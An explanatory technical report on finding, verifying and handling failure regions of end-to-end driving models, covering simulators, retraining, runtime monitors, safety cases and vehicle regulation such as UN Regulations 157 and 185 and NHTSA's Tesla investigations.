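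Sohail and colleagues report that the simulator detected 67% of the physical failures. This figure depends on their choice of equal numbers of simulated failures and passes. In a typical search, 70% of the patterns caused a simulated failure, and with that mix the simulator would have detected about 82% of the physical failures.

Some of the missed failures may be due to differences between the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so a rover that steered badly there had less room to recover. The two tests also defined leaving the track differently. For these reasons, the study can't show how many failures the simulator would have missed on an identical track.

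The study also tested only one network, and noise patches are very different from fog or low sun. The experimenters could add the same patches to real and simulated images, so they didn't have to simulate the cause of the failure. To show a low-sun failure, a simulator must also reproduce the glare accurately, and this experiment didn't test that.

### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which Gao and colleagues used in their 2026 tests of turns, rebuild scenes from recorded drives. They estimate the three-dimensional shape and colour of each scene from the recorded images, then draw the view from the simulated car's position.

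The drawn images should be most accurate on the recorded path, where the software has a real image from almost the same position. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves x metres sideways, an object at distance Z shifts by fx/Z pixels in the image. If the software has placed the object at distance Z′ instead, it draws the object in the wrong position by

$$e=f\,x\left|\frac{1}{Z}-\frac{1}{Z'}\right|\ \text{pixels}.$$

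Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the software places an object 11 metres away when it is really 10 metres away. The object's position in the image is then wrong by 0.9 pixels if the car is 10 centimetres off the recorded path, 9 pixels at 1 metre and 27 pixels at 3 metres. Moving sideways also reveals surfaces that the original camera did not record, such as the far side of a parked van, and the software has to leave these blank or fill them with made-up detail.

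The images are therefore least reliable when the model is failing. A car may drift by 0.3 metres because of a genuine steering error, then drift further because the images have become less realistic. On a real road, the model might have steered back. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator limited this problem by putting the car back once it had strayed by a metre.

The replayed human drives in Gao and colleagues' tests had high pass rates, but this doesn't establish that failures found in simulation are real. A replay follows the recorded path and doesn't steer from the images, so it tests the map and the scoring rules but not whether the images are realistic.

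A generative simulator uses a neural network to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. It can generate weather and traffic that nobody recorded. However, it uses each predicted image to predict the next, so errors can grow over time as well as with distance from the recorded path. The network was probably also trained on few recordings of cars leaving their lanes, so it might generate a plausible view from closer to the lane centre than the car really is, which would hide a failure.

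A developer can measure how far from the recorded path such a simulator is reliable. The test team drives the same road again with the car half a metre or a metre off-centre. The developer compares the model's steering on the real images from this drive with its steering on the simulator's images for the same positions. The simulator is unreliable at any offset where the difference exceeds the steering tolerance.

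### Checking a claimed region

Take the low-sun rule fitted earlier to ten simulated tests, which predicts failure on bends of up to 150 metres when the sun is at most 6.5 degrees high. A tester could check it in four steps:

1. Draw new tests at random from inside the region and just outside it, and run each one several times. The failures that the search found are a poor sample, because some may have been unlucky runs.
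2. Run the same tests in a second simulator with different physics and image rendering, after checking that the model can drive easy roads in both. Mark any conditions where the results differ as uncertain.
3. On a test track with plenty of room and a safety driver, test a random selection of conditions from inside and outside the region. The choice of bend sets the radius, and the time of day sets the height of the sun.
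4. Compare the failure rates inside and outside the region, and compare both with the simulated rates.

In a hypothetical example, the car fails 12 of 20 track runs inside the region and 1 of 20 just outside it. If the region made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 2,300 experiments, so the region is almost certainly real. The failure rate inside is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. The simulated rate of 83% is above that interval, so it was probably too high, and the tester should use the track result to recalculate the failure probability.

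The runs outside the region matter just as much, because a tester who repeats only the simulated failures can't discover that some simulated passes were wrong. Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare failures, since 20 passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

If the car rarely fails on the track, the tester can look for the cause by comparing the model's steering errors there with those in simulation. If the errors are equally large but the real car stays in its lane, the simulated vehicle dynamics are probably wrong. If the errors disappear on the track, the simulated glare was probably unrealistic, or haze softened the sun on the day of the test.

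## What can a developer do about a known failure region?

A developer can retrain the model on the region, keep the car out of it, or add a runtime monitor that warns or intervenes when failure seems likely. In one experiment from 2026, retraining roughly halved the collision rate in new scenes of the same kind. But retraining can also make a model brake for everything, or fix only the errors in the training scenes. Keeping the car out works only if the system can detect in time that the car is approaching the region. In simulators, monitors have detected most failures a few seconds ahead, but even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate per frame can interrupt needlessly several times an hour.

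### Retraining on found failures

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, retrained two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 50 scenes each. They searched for movements of one other vehicle that would make the planner collide. Rendering video for every attempt would have taken too long, so they searched with a surrogate that reuses the planner's planning layers but receives vehicle positions instead of images. For each scene, they calculated an escape path for the planner to learn, and dropped the 15% of movements that left no safe escape after a one-second delay. They then rendered each planner's 50 scenes as video and mixed them with ordinary driving data for the retraining.

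They tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator in which another vehicle stands in the way, approaches head-on or comes from the side. These are the collision rates:

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from disturbed positions | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes found against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
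| Scenes found against the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The test scenes were new to the planners, and NeuroNCAP renders its images by a different method from the one used for the training videos. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes found against SparseDrive helped no more than training it on scripted scenes with the same kind of escape path. Its collision rate was 30.8% in both cases. A developer therefore can't assume that training on failures found in one model will repair another.

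The evidence that nothing else got worse is weaker, because it comes only from open-loop tests. On ordinary recorded drives, the planners' collision rates hardly changed, and SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 metres.

Ruling out new failures takes many tests. If retraining removes 80% of the failures in the low-sun example, where the region accounts for 0.1% of driving, a new weakness affecting 0.08% of driving would cancel the gain. By the rule of three, ruling out such a weakness takes about 3,750 random drives without a failure.

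### Braking for everything

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a map of failure rates to decide what to train on next. In their main task, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They divided the scenarios into four groups by how much time is left before a collision when the pedestrian becomes visible, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. After each round of training, they measured each group's failure rate and generated new scenes in proportion to it. For example, if the groups failed 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, they would divide the next 400 scenes into 160, 120, 80 and 40.

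They tested the models on 200 scenarios that were not used for training or model selection. After five rounds, the share of scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 26.1% to 57.9% for the AutoVLA model and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive. These results are open-loop, but the group also reports improvement in closed loop. On a real vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in 4 of 5 trials after retraining, compared with 1 of 5 before. If retraining made no difference, a gain at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

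Each training scene had a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left the twins out, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, because the model braked indiscriminately. With the twins, it braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the pedestrian-free test scenes. Even with the twins, both models mainly learned to slow down before reaching a parked vehicle, and their braking once the pedestrian appeared improved little.

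One repair can also make another less effective. After the group trained the original models to stop at stop signs, the models stopped before the line in 89.7% and 66.7% of cases. With the same training, models that the group had already retrained for pedestrians did so in only 59.9% and 35.8% of cases.

### Repairs that don't carry over

Gao and colleagues, who built the LaWanle benchmark of turns, found that training their model to correct errors helped only with the kind of error it was trained on. They pushed a simulated car off its line at junctions and trained the model to steer back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a copy trained for equally long without the new data recovered from 14. But on turns without a push, the model did no better than the copy on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

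The model had learned to rely too much on the navigation route. On Odyssey, whose route can lie metres away from the lane, it completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. With a route that followed the lane exactly, it completed 11. Gao and colleagues then shifted the route at random during training, and the model seemed to pass 8 or 9 percentage points more turns on Odyssey than before. But a copy trained equally long on the old data also improved, which showed that most of the gain came from the extra training time rather than the new data.

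Training the model on positions it had reached by itself worked much better. The group started from openpilot's lane-keeping model, which passed 19% of turns in the AlpaSim simulator. Training on human drives raised this to 51%. The group then let the model drive and labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human's line, which raised the pass rate to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the group had trained on neither simulator. Leaving out the positions reached by the model lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

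Real driving can supply such positions too. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) collects moments when a human took over from the model, corrects the human's imperfect reactions, and trains on the corrected data. Closed-loop success over five kinds of difficult scenario rose from 70.9% to 81.6%. *RefineDrive* (2026) instead collects failures by running the model on its own training scenarios. This is convenient, but many of a model's weaknesses don't show up on its training data.

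### Keeping the car out

A developer can also remove the region from the operational design domain (ODD), but the car then has to recognise the region before entering it. It can't do this if the region is an unnamed cluster of learned features, or a set of scenes that count as "hard" only because the planner failed in them. If the car detects a condition imperfectly, excluding that condition prevents only some of the failures. For example, if a fog sensor misses 10% of foggy driving, about 10% of the fog failures remain.

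Low sun on tight bends is a favourable case because the car can calculate most of what it needs. The time, date and position give the sun's height and direction, and a map gives the road's direction, its slope and the radius of the next bend. Slope matters because a car climbing a 5% gradient points its camera about 3 degrees upwards, which lowers the sun in the image by the same angle.

Excluding only the conditions covered by the rule fitted earlier to ten tests would leave 6 of the 36 failing cells in use. The smallest box that contains all 36 runs to 8 degrees and 200 metres. Suppose the developer adds 3 degrees for slopes, 1 degree for errors in the simulated boundary, and 50 metres for errors in the map. If driving stays evenly spread over the wider ranges, the losses are:

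| Excluded conditions | Failing cells excluded | Ordinary driving lost | Mountain shuttle driving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun up to 6.5°, radius up to 150 m | 30 of 36 | 0.10% | 4.5% |
| Sun up to 8°, radius up to 200 m | 36 of 36 | 0.18% | 8% |
| Sun up to 12°, radius up to 250 m | 36 of 36 | 0.34% | 15% |

The margin nearly doubles the excluded time. The car also needs to detect whether the sun is shining into the camera. If clouds, hills or buildings block the sun half the time and the car can't detect this, the developer has to exclude those times too, which doubles the total again.

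These percentages understate the inconvenience, because one bend can make a whole route unusable for the car. On a half-hour commute with one tight bend facing the evening sun, the car spends only a few seconds in the region, but it can't make the trip without a detour or a human driver.

Slowing down may be a better restriction. For the invented model in the section on steering errors, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removed most of the failure region. The developer would have to test the model at the lower speed, since its steering may also change with speed.

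### Monitoring for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor can react to conditions that no map or clock reveals. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana presented in 2019, checks whether the camera image resembles those from normal driving:

1. The developer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on images from normal drives.
2. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. It tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes.
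3. The developer fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The alarm threshold is the value that a chosen share of these errors should exceed. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038, which gives a threshold of 0.056 for a 5% share and 0.065 for 1%.
4. During a drive, the monitor averages the error over recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't set it off, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

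The group tested it on three steering models in the Udacity simulator, with darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a detection if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the 5% threshold, the best-known version detected 77% of 526 failures and raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows. With the 1% threshold, it detected 56% and raised false alarms in 0.2%. The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which doesn't match its results.

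The monitor still predicted failures about six seconds ahead, but the weather and light in the tests changed gradually over a minute. Stocco and Calzana acknowledge that this may have made early warning easier. Sun glare at a tunnel exit would appear without that gradual change.

### Predicting the model's own error

In 2018, Hecker and colleagues trained a failure predictor on a driving model's past mistakes. They split their recordings into three equal parts and trained the driving model on the first. They ran it on the second to see where it differed from the human driver, and trained the predictor to recognise stretches where a large difference would occur within two seconds. They tested on the third part.

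They ranked scenes by predicted danger and assumed that a human would drive the worst ones. For a human share of 25%, they report a "safety gain" over handing over at regular intervals of 19% under their strictest failure limits and 154% under the loosest. They don't define this gain. If it compares the numbers of remaining failures, the predictor avoided about 37% of failures under the strictest limits and 70% under the loosest, compared with 25% for regular handovers.

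A system that needs a human for a quarter of the drive isn't very useful, and the study gives no false-alarm rate.

### Disagreement among several models

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained copies of one steering model from different random starting points. If five copies steer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, they agree. If they steer −0.5, 1.0, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.1 degrees, the average is still about 2 degrees, but the wide spread suggests that the models haven't learned what to do. An alarm goes off when the spread exceeds a threshold, which, as in SelfOracle, comes from a gamma distribution fitted to normal driving.

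The group also tested dropout, in which one model is run many times with random parts switched off. The test contained 265 failures at 30 mph, caused by bad weather or by deliberate faults in the steering model. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that correctly predicted a failure, averaged over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Detected 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Precision | Time per image |
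|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| 50 models | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

In extreme weather, the five-model version of these ensembles had a precision of only 42%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that they detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few models. Precision also depends on how common failures are, and this test had 265 failures but only three simulations of normal driving to measure false alarms. The same monitor would have far lower precision on the road, where failures are rarer.

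Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator research in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 2.7 seconds to stop from that speed, but 5.4 seconds from 60 mph.

### What monitors may miss

Results from 2026 suggest that these monitors could miss some failures. Seyam and colleagues report that in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP, the planner had detected the other vehicle but still chose a bad path. A monitor for unfamiliar images might not flag these cases, and an ensemble would help only if its members chose different paths.

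Some failures, such as many of those on the LaWanle turns, also develop too late for an early warning. At 30 km/h, a car 10 metres from the entry reaches it in 1.2 seconds.

*DriveTTO* (2026) tries to correct the plan instead of warning a human, by searching for a better path while the car is driving. Of 198 plans with a score of zero, it rescued about 102 on average, but it also gave 41 other plans a score of zero. A developer therefore has to count the failures that a correction introduces, as with retraining.

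### Few false alarms per frame, many per hour

A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If a monitor raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000, it interrupts about seven times an hour when those frames are scattered at random, and about once every 80 minutes when they come in runs of ten.

SelfOracle's rates are per three-second window, and an hour has 1,200 of these windows. The table assumes that the car would fail once in 100 hours of driving and that normal driving is similar to normal driving in the simulator.

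| SelfOracle threshold | Failures detected | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 55 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 1% | 56% | 2.4 | 1 in 430 |

A driver who receives 430 alarms for every real failure will probably stop reacting to them. Stopping the car automatically at each alarm would be worse, because stopping in traffic is itself dangerous. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, the monitor would have to raise them in no more than 0.008% of windows.

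A developer who knows the failure region can reduce false alarms by letting the monitor intervene only there. Suppose the region covers bends of up to 200 metres with the sun at most 8 degrees high, which is 0.18% of driving. SelfOracle's stricter version raised false alarms in 5.2% of harmless windows in unusual conditions, much more often than in normal driving. Even at that higher rate, the car would have only about one false alarm in nine hours. However, the monitor would not intervene in failures outside the region.

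### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that fixing failures one by one may hardly reduce the total risk, because most of the risk may come from a very large number of different situations that are each extremely rare (a heavy-tailed distribution).

Let failures of kind i occur at a rate of pᵢ per hour. If testers drive for n hours and developers perfectly fix every kind they see, the expected share of the risk that remains is

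$$\frac{\sum_i p_i e^{-np_i}}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Two hypothetical cars each fail once in 10,000 hours. One has 10 kinds of failure that each occur once in 100,000 hours, and the other has 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion hours. After a million hours of testing, each car has failed about 100 times. The first car's developers have almost certainly seen all 10 kinds and can remove nearly all the risk by fixing them. Fixing every failure seen in the second car removes only about 0.1% of its risk, because testing has revealed about 100 of the 100,000 kinds.

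But failures form regions, so one repair can prevent many failures that nobody has seen. If the second car's 100,000 kinds of failure fall into 100 regions of 1,000 kinds each, and each repair fixes a whole region, the same million hours of testing removes 63% of the risk. If each repair fixes only ten kinds, the testing removes about 1%.

The argument therefore depends on how far repairs carry over to situations outside the training data. In experiments by Seyam and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, retraining reduced failures in scenes the models had never encountered, which supports the reply. But those scenes contained the same kinds of danger as the training scenes. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which also trains a model on failures its own driving causes, reports that the model still fails in entirely new scenarios with unfamiliar objects, such as a wall. And the model that Gao and colleagues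 taught to recover from pushes didn't get better at ordinary turns through the same junctions.

Retraining and exclusion can't target a region nobody has found. A monitor can still react in such a region if the images are unfamiliar or the models disagree. But the tests of SelfOracle and the ensembles used weather, darkness and faulty steering models, so they don't show how well either would detect a new kind of failure.

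## What do safety cases and vehicle approval require of this evidence?

In a safety case, the developer has to connect a failure region to the harm it could cause, explain what has been done about it, and estimate the remaining risk. None of the main standards sets an acceptable rate for such failures, and few vehicle regulations set numerical requirements for lane keeping. European and United Nations rules require an authority to examine the developer's reasoning before approving a vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates afterwards. Developers and safety researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough, and the question is hardest to answer for end-to-end models.

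### The parts of a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of new UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. For a steering model that fails in low sun, its parts might look like this:

- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "lane departures in low sun will cause no more than one death in a billion hours of driving".
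- The context fixes what the claim covers, including the version of the model, the roads, the speeds and the rest of the operational design domain.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the car stays out of low sun on tight bends, and tests found no lane departures elsewhere.
- The evidence consists of test results, recorded drives, failure maps and proofs.
- Counter-evidence is anything that weakens the claim, such as a lane departure on a bend that the failure map marks as safe.

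Developers have an obvious reason to leave out counter-evidence. Counter-evidence can also emerge after a supposed repair. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports such a case at Waymo, whose robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after that date. In November 2026, it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate.

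Waymo's installation records show only that the cars received the update. Separate tests are needed to show that it worked.

### A safety-case fragment for low sun

This fragment is about an invented driverless shuttle that uses the steering model from the low-sun example. The shuttle is as wide as Ghalan and colleagues' car and drives at 20 mph in the 3.5-metre lane used earlier.

| Step | Statement | Evidence | What would count against it |
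|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Leaving the lane could kill someone | Crash records | None needed, since this is the cautious assumption |
| Steering tolerance | An error of 0.84° held for 1.85 seconds uses up the 0.668 m of room | Lane and car measurements, bicycle model | The model takes longer than 1.85 seconds to correct itself |
| Failure region | The model fails with the sun up to 11° high on bends of up to 275 m | Simulated grid, checked on a track | A failure at 13°, or a second region |
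| Response | The shuttle doesn't drive with the sun up to 15° high on bends of up to 325 m | Tests of the clock, map and positioning | The shuttle enters such a bend anyway |
| Remaining risk | At most one death in a billion hours | The calculation below | More entries or lane departures than assumed |

The failure region is larger here than in earlier sections because the failure criterion is stricter. Earlier, a drive failed if the car strayed by more than 1 metre, which gave 36 failing cells on the grid. The shuttle has only 0.668 metres of room, and that limit gives 66 failing cells. In a safety case, the limit has to come from the hazard. A developer who kept the 1-metre limit would miss 30 cells in which part of the shuttle leaves its lane.

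The response keeps the earlier margins of 4 degrees and 50 metres. If driving is spread over the wider ranges as evenly as before, the shuttle loses about 0.55% of its driving time, compared with 0.34% for the earlier exclusion.

The 66 cells account for about 0.19% of driving, or roughly 7 seconds per hour. If each bend takes about 7 seconds to drive, the shuttle would meet one an hour if nothing kept it out. The rest of the calculation uses these invented values:

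| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Bends in the failure region per hour | 1 |
| The exclusion fails to keep the shuttle out | 1 in 1,000 |
| The shuttle leaves its lane | Always |
| The runtime monitor doesn't stop it in time | 1 in 2 |
| The shuttle hits something | 1 in 10 |
| Someone dies | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying them gives

$$1\times10^{-3}\times1\times0.5\times0.1\times10^{-3}=5\times10^{-8}\ \text{deaths per hour},$$

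or one death in 20 million hours. This is fifty times the rate in the claim, so the fragment fails as it stands. If everything else stays the same, the exclusion may fail only once in 50,000 bends. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 150,000 approaches without a failure, by the rule of three. A second, independent check, such as a light sensor beside the camera, may be cheaper.

The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent. If glare makes the monitor fail whenever it makes the steering model fail, the monitor catches none of those failures and the risk doubles.

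All of this concerns a region the team has found. Suppose the shuttle also drives 100,000 random hours outside the excluded conditions, about 2 million miles, without leaving its lane. The 95% upper bound on lane departures there is 3 in 100,000 hours. Nobody knows whether the monitor would react to an undiscovered weakness, so the team shouldn't count on it. The bound on deaths is then

$$3\times10^{-5}\times0.1\times10^{-3}=3\times10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}.$$

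Once the team has fixed the exclusion, this bound is three times the risk the team accepts for low sun. Most of the risk the team can't rule out is therefore in conditions where it has found nothing wrong.

### Where a failure region fits in the standards

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could control it. Grade D requires the strictest safety measures. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW used this and other standards for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper points out that ISO 26262 treats the specification as safe and covers only deviations from it. If the specification doesn't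 require the car to adapt its speed to potholes, hitting one too fast isn't a malfunction.

A steering model that drifts in low sun may be running exactly as its developers built it, so the same gap applies. Even with a requirement to stay in lane in low sun, ISO 26262 fits poorly because it expects developers to resolve every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unsuitable for perception, where some failures always remain. The standard fits the response much better, since a stopped clock or a crash in the shuttle's map software is an ordinary fault.

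ISO 21448 covers the failure region itself, because it addresses hazards that arise even though no component has broken down (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF). It defines a condition that exposes a weakness as a triggering condition, which here is low sun on a tight bend. The standard distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and developers have to reduce both. Finding the low-sun region makes it a known hazardous scenario, and if the exclusion works, the scenario is no longer hazardous. Developers also have to argue that the remaining unknown hazardous scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

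ISO 21448 doesn't specify what "sufficiently" means. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) finds no guidance in it on setting a numerical limit for the unknown conditions. Werling and colleagues similarly complain that the standard suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components but is vague about how. In the shuttle example, someone had to decide that low sun may cause at most one death in a billion hours, and no step in ISO 21448 produces that number.

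ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to components that use artificial intelligence and puts more emphasis on data and development tools. If the shuttle's developers followed it, they would examine how many low-sun bends the training data contains. But according to Werling and colleagues, the specification assumes that someone has already worked out the performance targets for the AI component.

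UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product, including maintenance, the people around the vehicle and what happens after release. Koopman, whose heavy-tail argument appeared in the previous section, led its development. The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address and requires independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for performance. It also requires developers to choose measurements that would show, while the vehicle is in use, if a claim in the safety case is false. For the shuttle, one such measurement is how often it enters an excluded bend.

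The University of York's AMLAS method covers only the learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verifying the model, and deploying it. In the shuttle example, the steering tolerance becomes a requirement at the second stage, and tests inside and outside the region belong to verification. At deployment, developers have to record erroneous behaviour and consider how the rest of the system will handle it. AMLAS helps structure the argument about the steering model, but it can't supply the exclusion's 1-in-1,000 failure rate, because the clock and map aren't part of the model.

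### A driver changes the calculation

Werling and colleagues use lane keeping to show how much easier the safety argument is when a driver is supervising. If a car steers violently out of its lane, even a driver with both hands on the wheel can't stop it, so they assign this hazard grade D. A simple limit on steering force prevents it without interpreting the camera image. The limit doesn't prevent a gentle drift, but the driver can probably correct that. Their example of an acceptable rate is one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours, which field tests can demonstrate. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough.

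The low-sun failures are gentle drifts of this kind. With an attentive driver, the whole region might be acceptable without any exclusion if the car drifts out no more than once in 1,000 hours. In the shuttle example, it would drift out once an hour. Without a driver, the steering model and its safeguards have to keep the car safe on their own. A developer who removes the driver therefore can't simply reuse the safety case for a driver-assistance system, even if the steering model is identical.

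The argument also assumes that drivers notice in time, which NHTSA's investigation of Tesla calls into question.

### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. It comes closest to a numerical limit on lane keeping. The outer edge of the front tyre may not cross the outer edge of the lane marking. This differs from requiring the whole car to stay inside the lane, because the mirrors may project over the line. Suppose the shuttle measures 1.85 metres across its tyres and the markings on either side of the 3.5-metre lane are 15 centimetres wide. Its room on each side is then

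$$\frac{3.50-1.85}{2}+0.15=0.975\ \text{metres}.$$

With that limit, the low-sun region shrinks from 66 cells back to 36, and the steering tolerance at 20 mph rises from 0.84 to about 1.2 degrees. The regulation wouldn't cover the shuttle's roads, but its measure can be applied to any lane. A vehicle could satisfy that measure and still hit a cyclist with its wing mirror.

The regulation's lane-keeping test on a track only has to last five minutes, which is far too short to find a failure region such as low sun on a tight bend. Finding one depends on the audit, in which the authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept and its processes for discovering hazards. After approval, the manufacturer has to report critical incidents and safety gaps.

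UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems. It requires an audit, a declaration of the system's limits, and reports on how the system performs in use, but it sets no tolerance for steering error in degrees or metres.

The UN body responsible for vehicle rules adopted two instruments for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both require a safety case and a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling hazards. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, numbered 185 in the version published by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also involves countries outside that arrangement, including the United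 States, and takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

As of December 2026, the UN Regulation had been adopted but was not confirmed to be in force. Under the 1958 treaty, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, and that period can't end before late December. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), an adopted regulation then comes into force on its stated date for every member country that has neither objected nor declared that it won't apply the regulation yet. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International wrote that the rules would come into force in about a month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

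Neither instrument reduces safety to a single performance figure. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The Global Technical Regulation also requires virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A failure map could support a safety case, but an authority would have to judge whether it was good enough.

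EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, covers fully automated vehicles. It gives an indicative overall risk figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The first version of the shuttle's calculation put the risk from lane departures in low sun alone at 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, half of the regulation's figure.

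Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the details to later rules, and in 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the new UN rules to help automated vehicles reach British roads.

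| Rule | Number for lane keeping | Safety case or audit | Known limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Tyre may not cross the lane marking | Audit | Declared to the authority; critical incidents reported |
| UN Regulation 171 | No fixed tolerance | Audit | Declared to the authority and explained to drivers |
| UN Regulation 185 (adopted June 2026) | No single performance figure | Safety case and audit | Addressed in the safety case; monitoring reports |
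| UN Global Technical Regulation (adopted June 2026) | No single performance figure | Safety case | Addressed in the safety case; monitoring reports |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | None for lane keeping; indicative overall risk figure | Audit | Declared to the authority; incidents reported |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None | Government authorisation; details in later rules | Offence to withhold certain safety information |
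| US federal law | None | Neither | Safety defects and certain crashes reported |

### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows that these standards have little to do with a steering model. Tesla put the car into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

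According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the most difficult question for Tesla concerns a rule that drivers must operate the brakes with a foot control, and others concern mirrors and turn signals. A car can therefore face regulatory questions for lacking a brake pedal, although no federal standard limits how far its software may let it drift in its lane.

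Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of the answers. A safety case that only the regulator can read may still be sound, but outside researchers can't look for evidence against it.

If a developer finds a failure region before release, federal law requires a report only if the weakness amounts to a safety defect. Deciding when a gradual loss of performance becomes a safety defect can be hard, and NHTSA has had to make that judgment in its investigation of Tesla.

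### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in use. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles at 2,410,002 and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

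NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. By then it had grown to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes the alleged defect more specifically, as FSD's failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD warned the driver only immediately before the crash or not at all.

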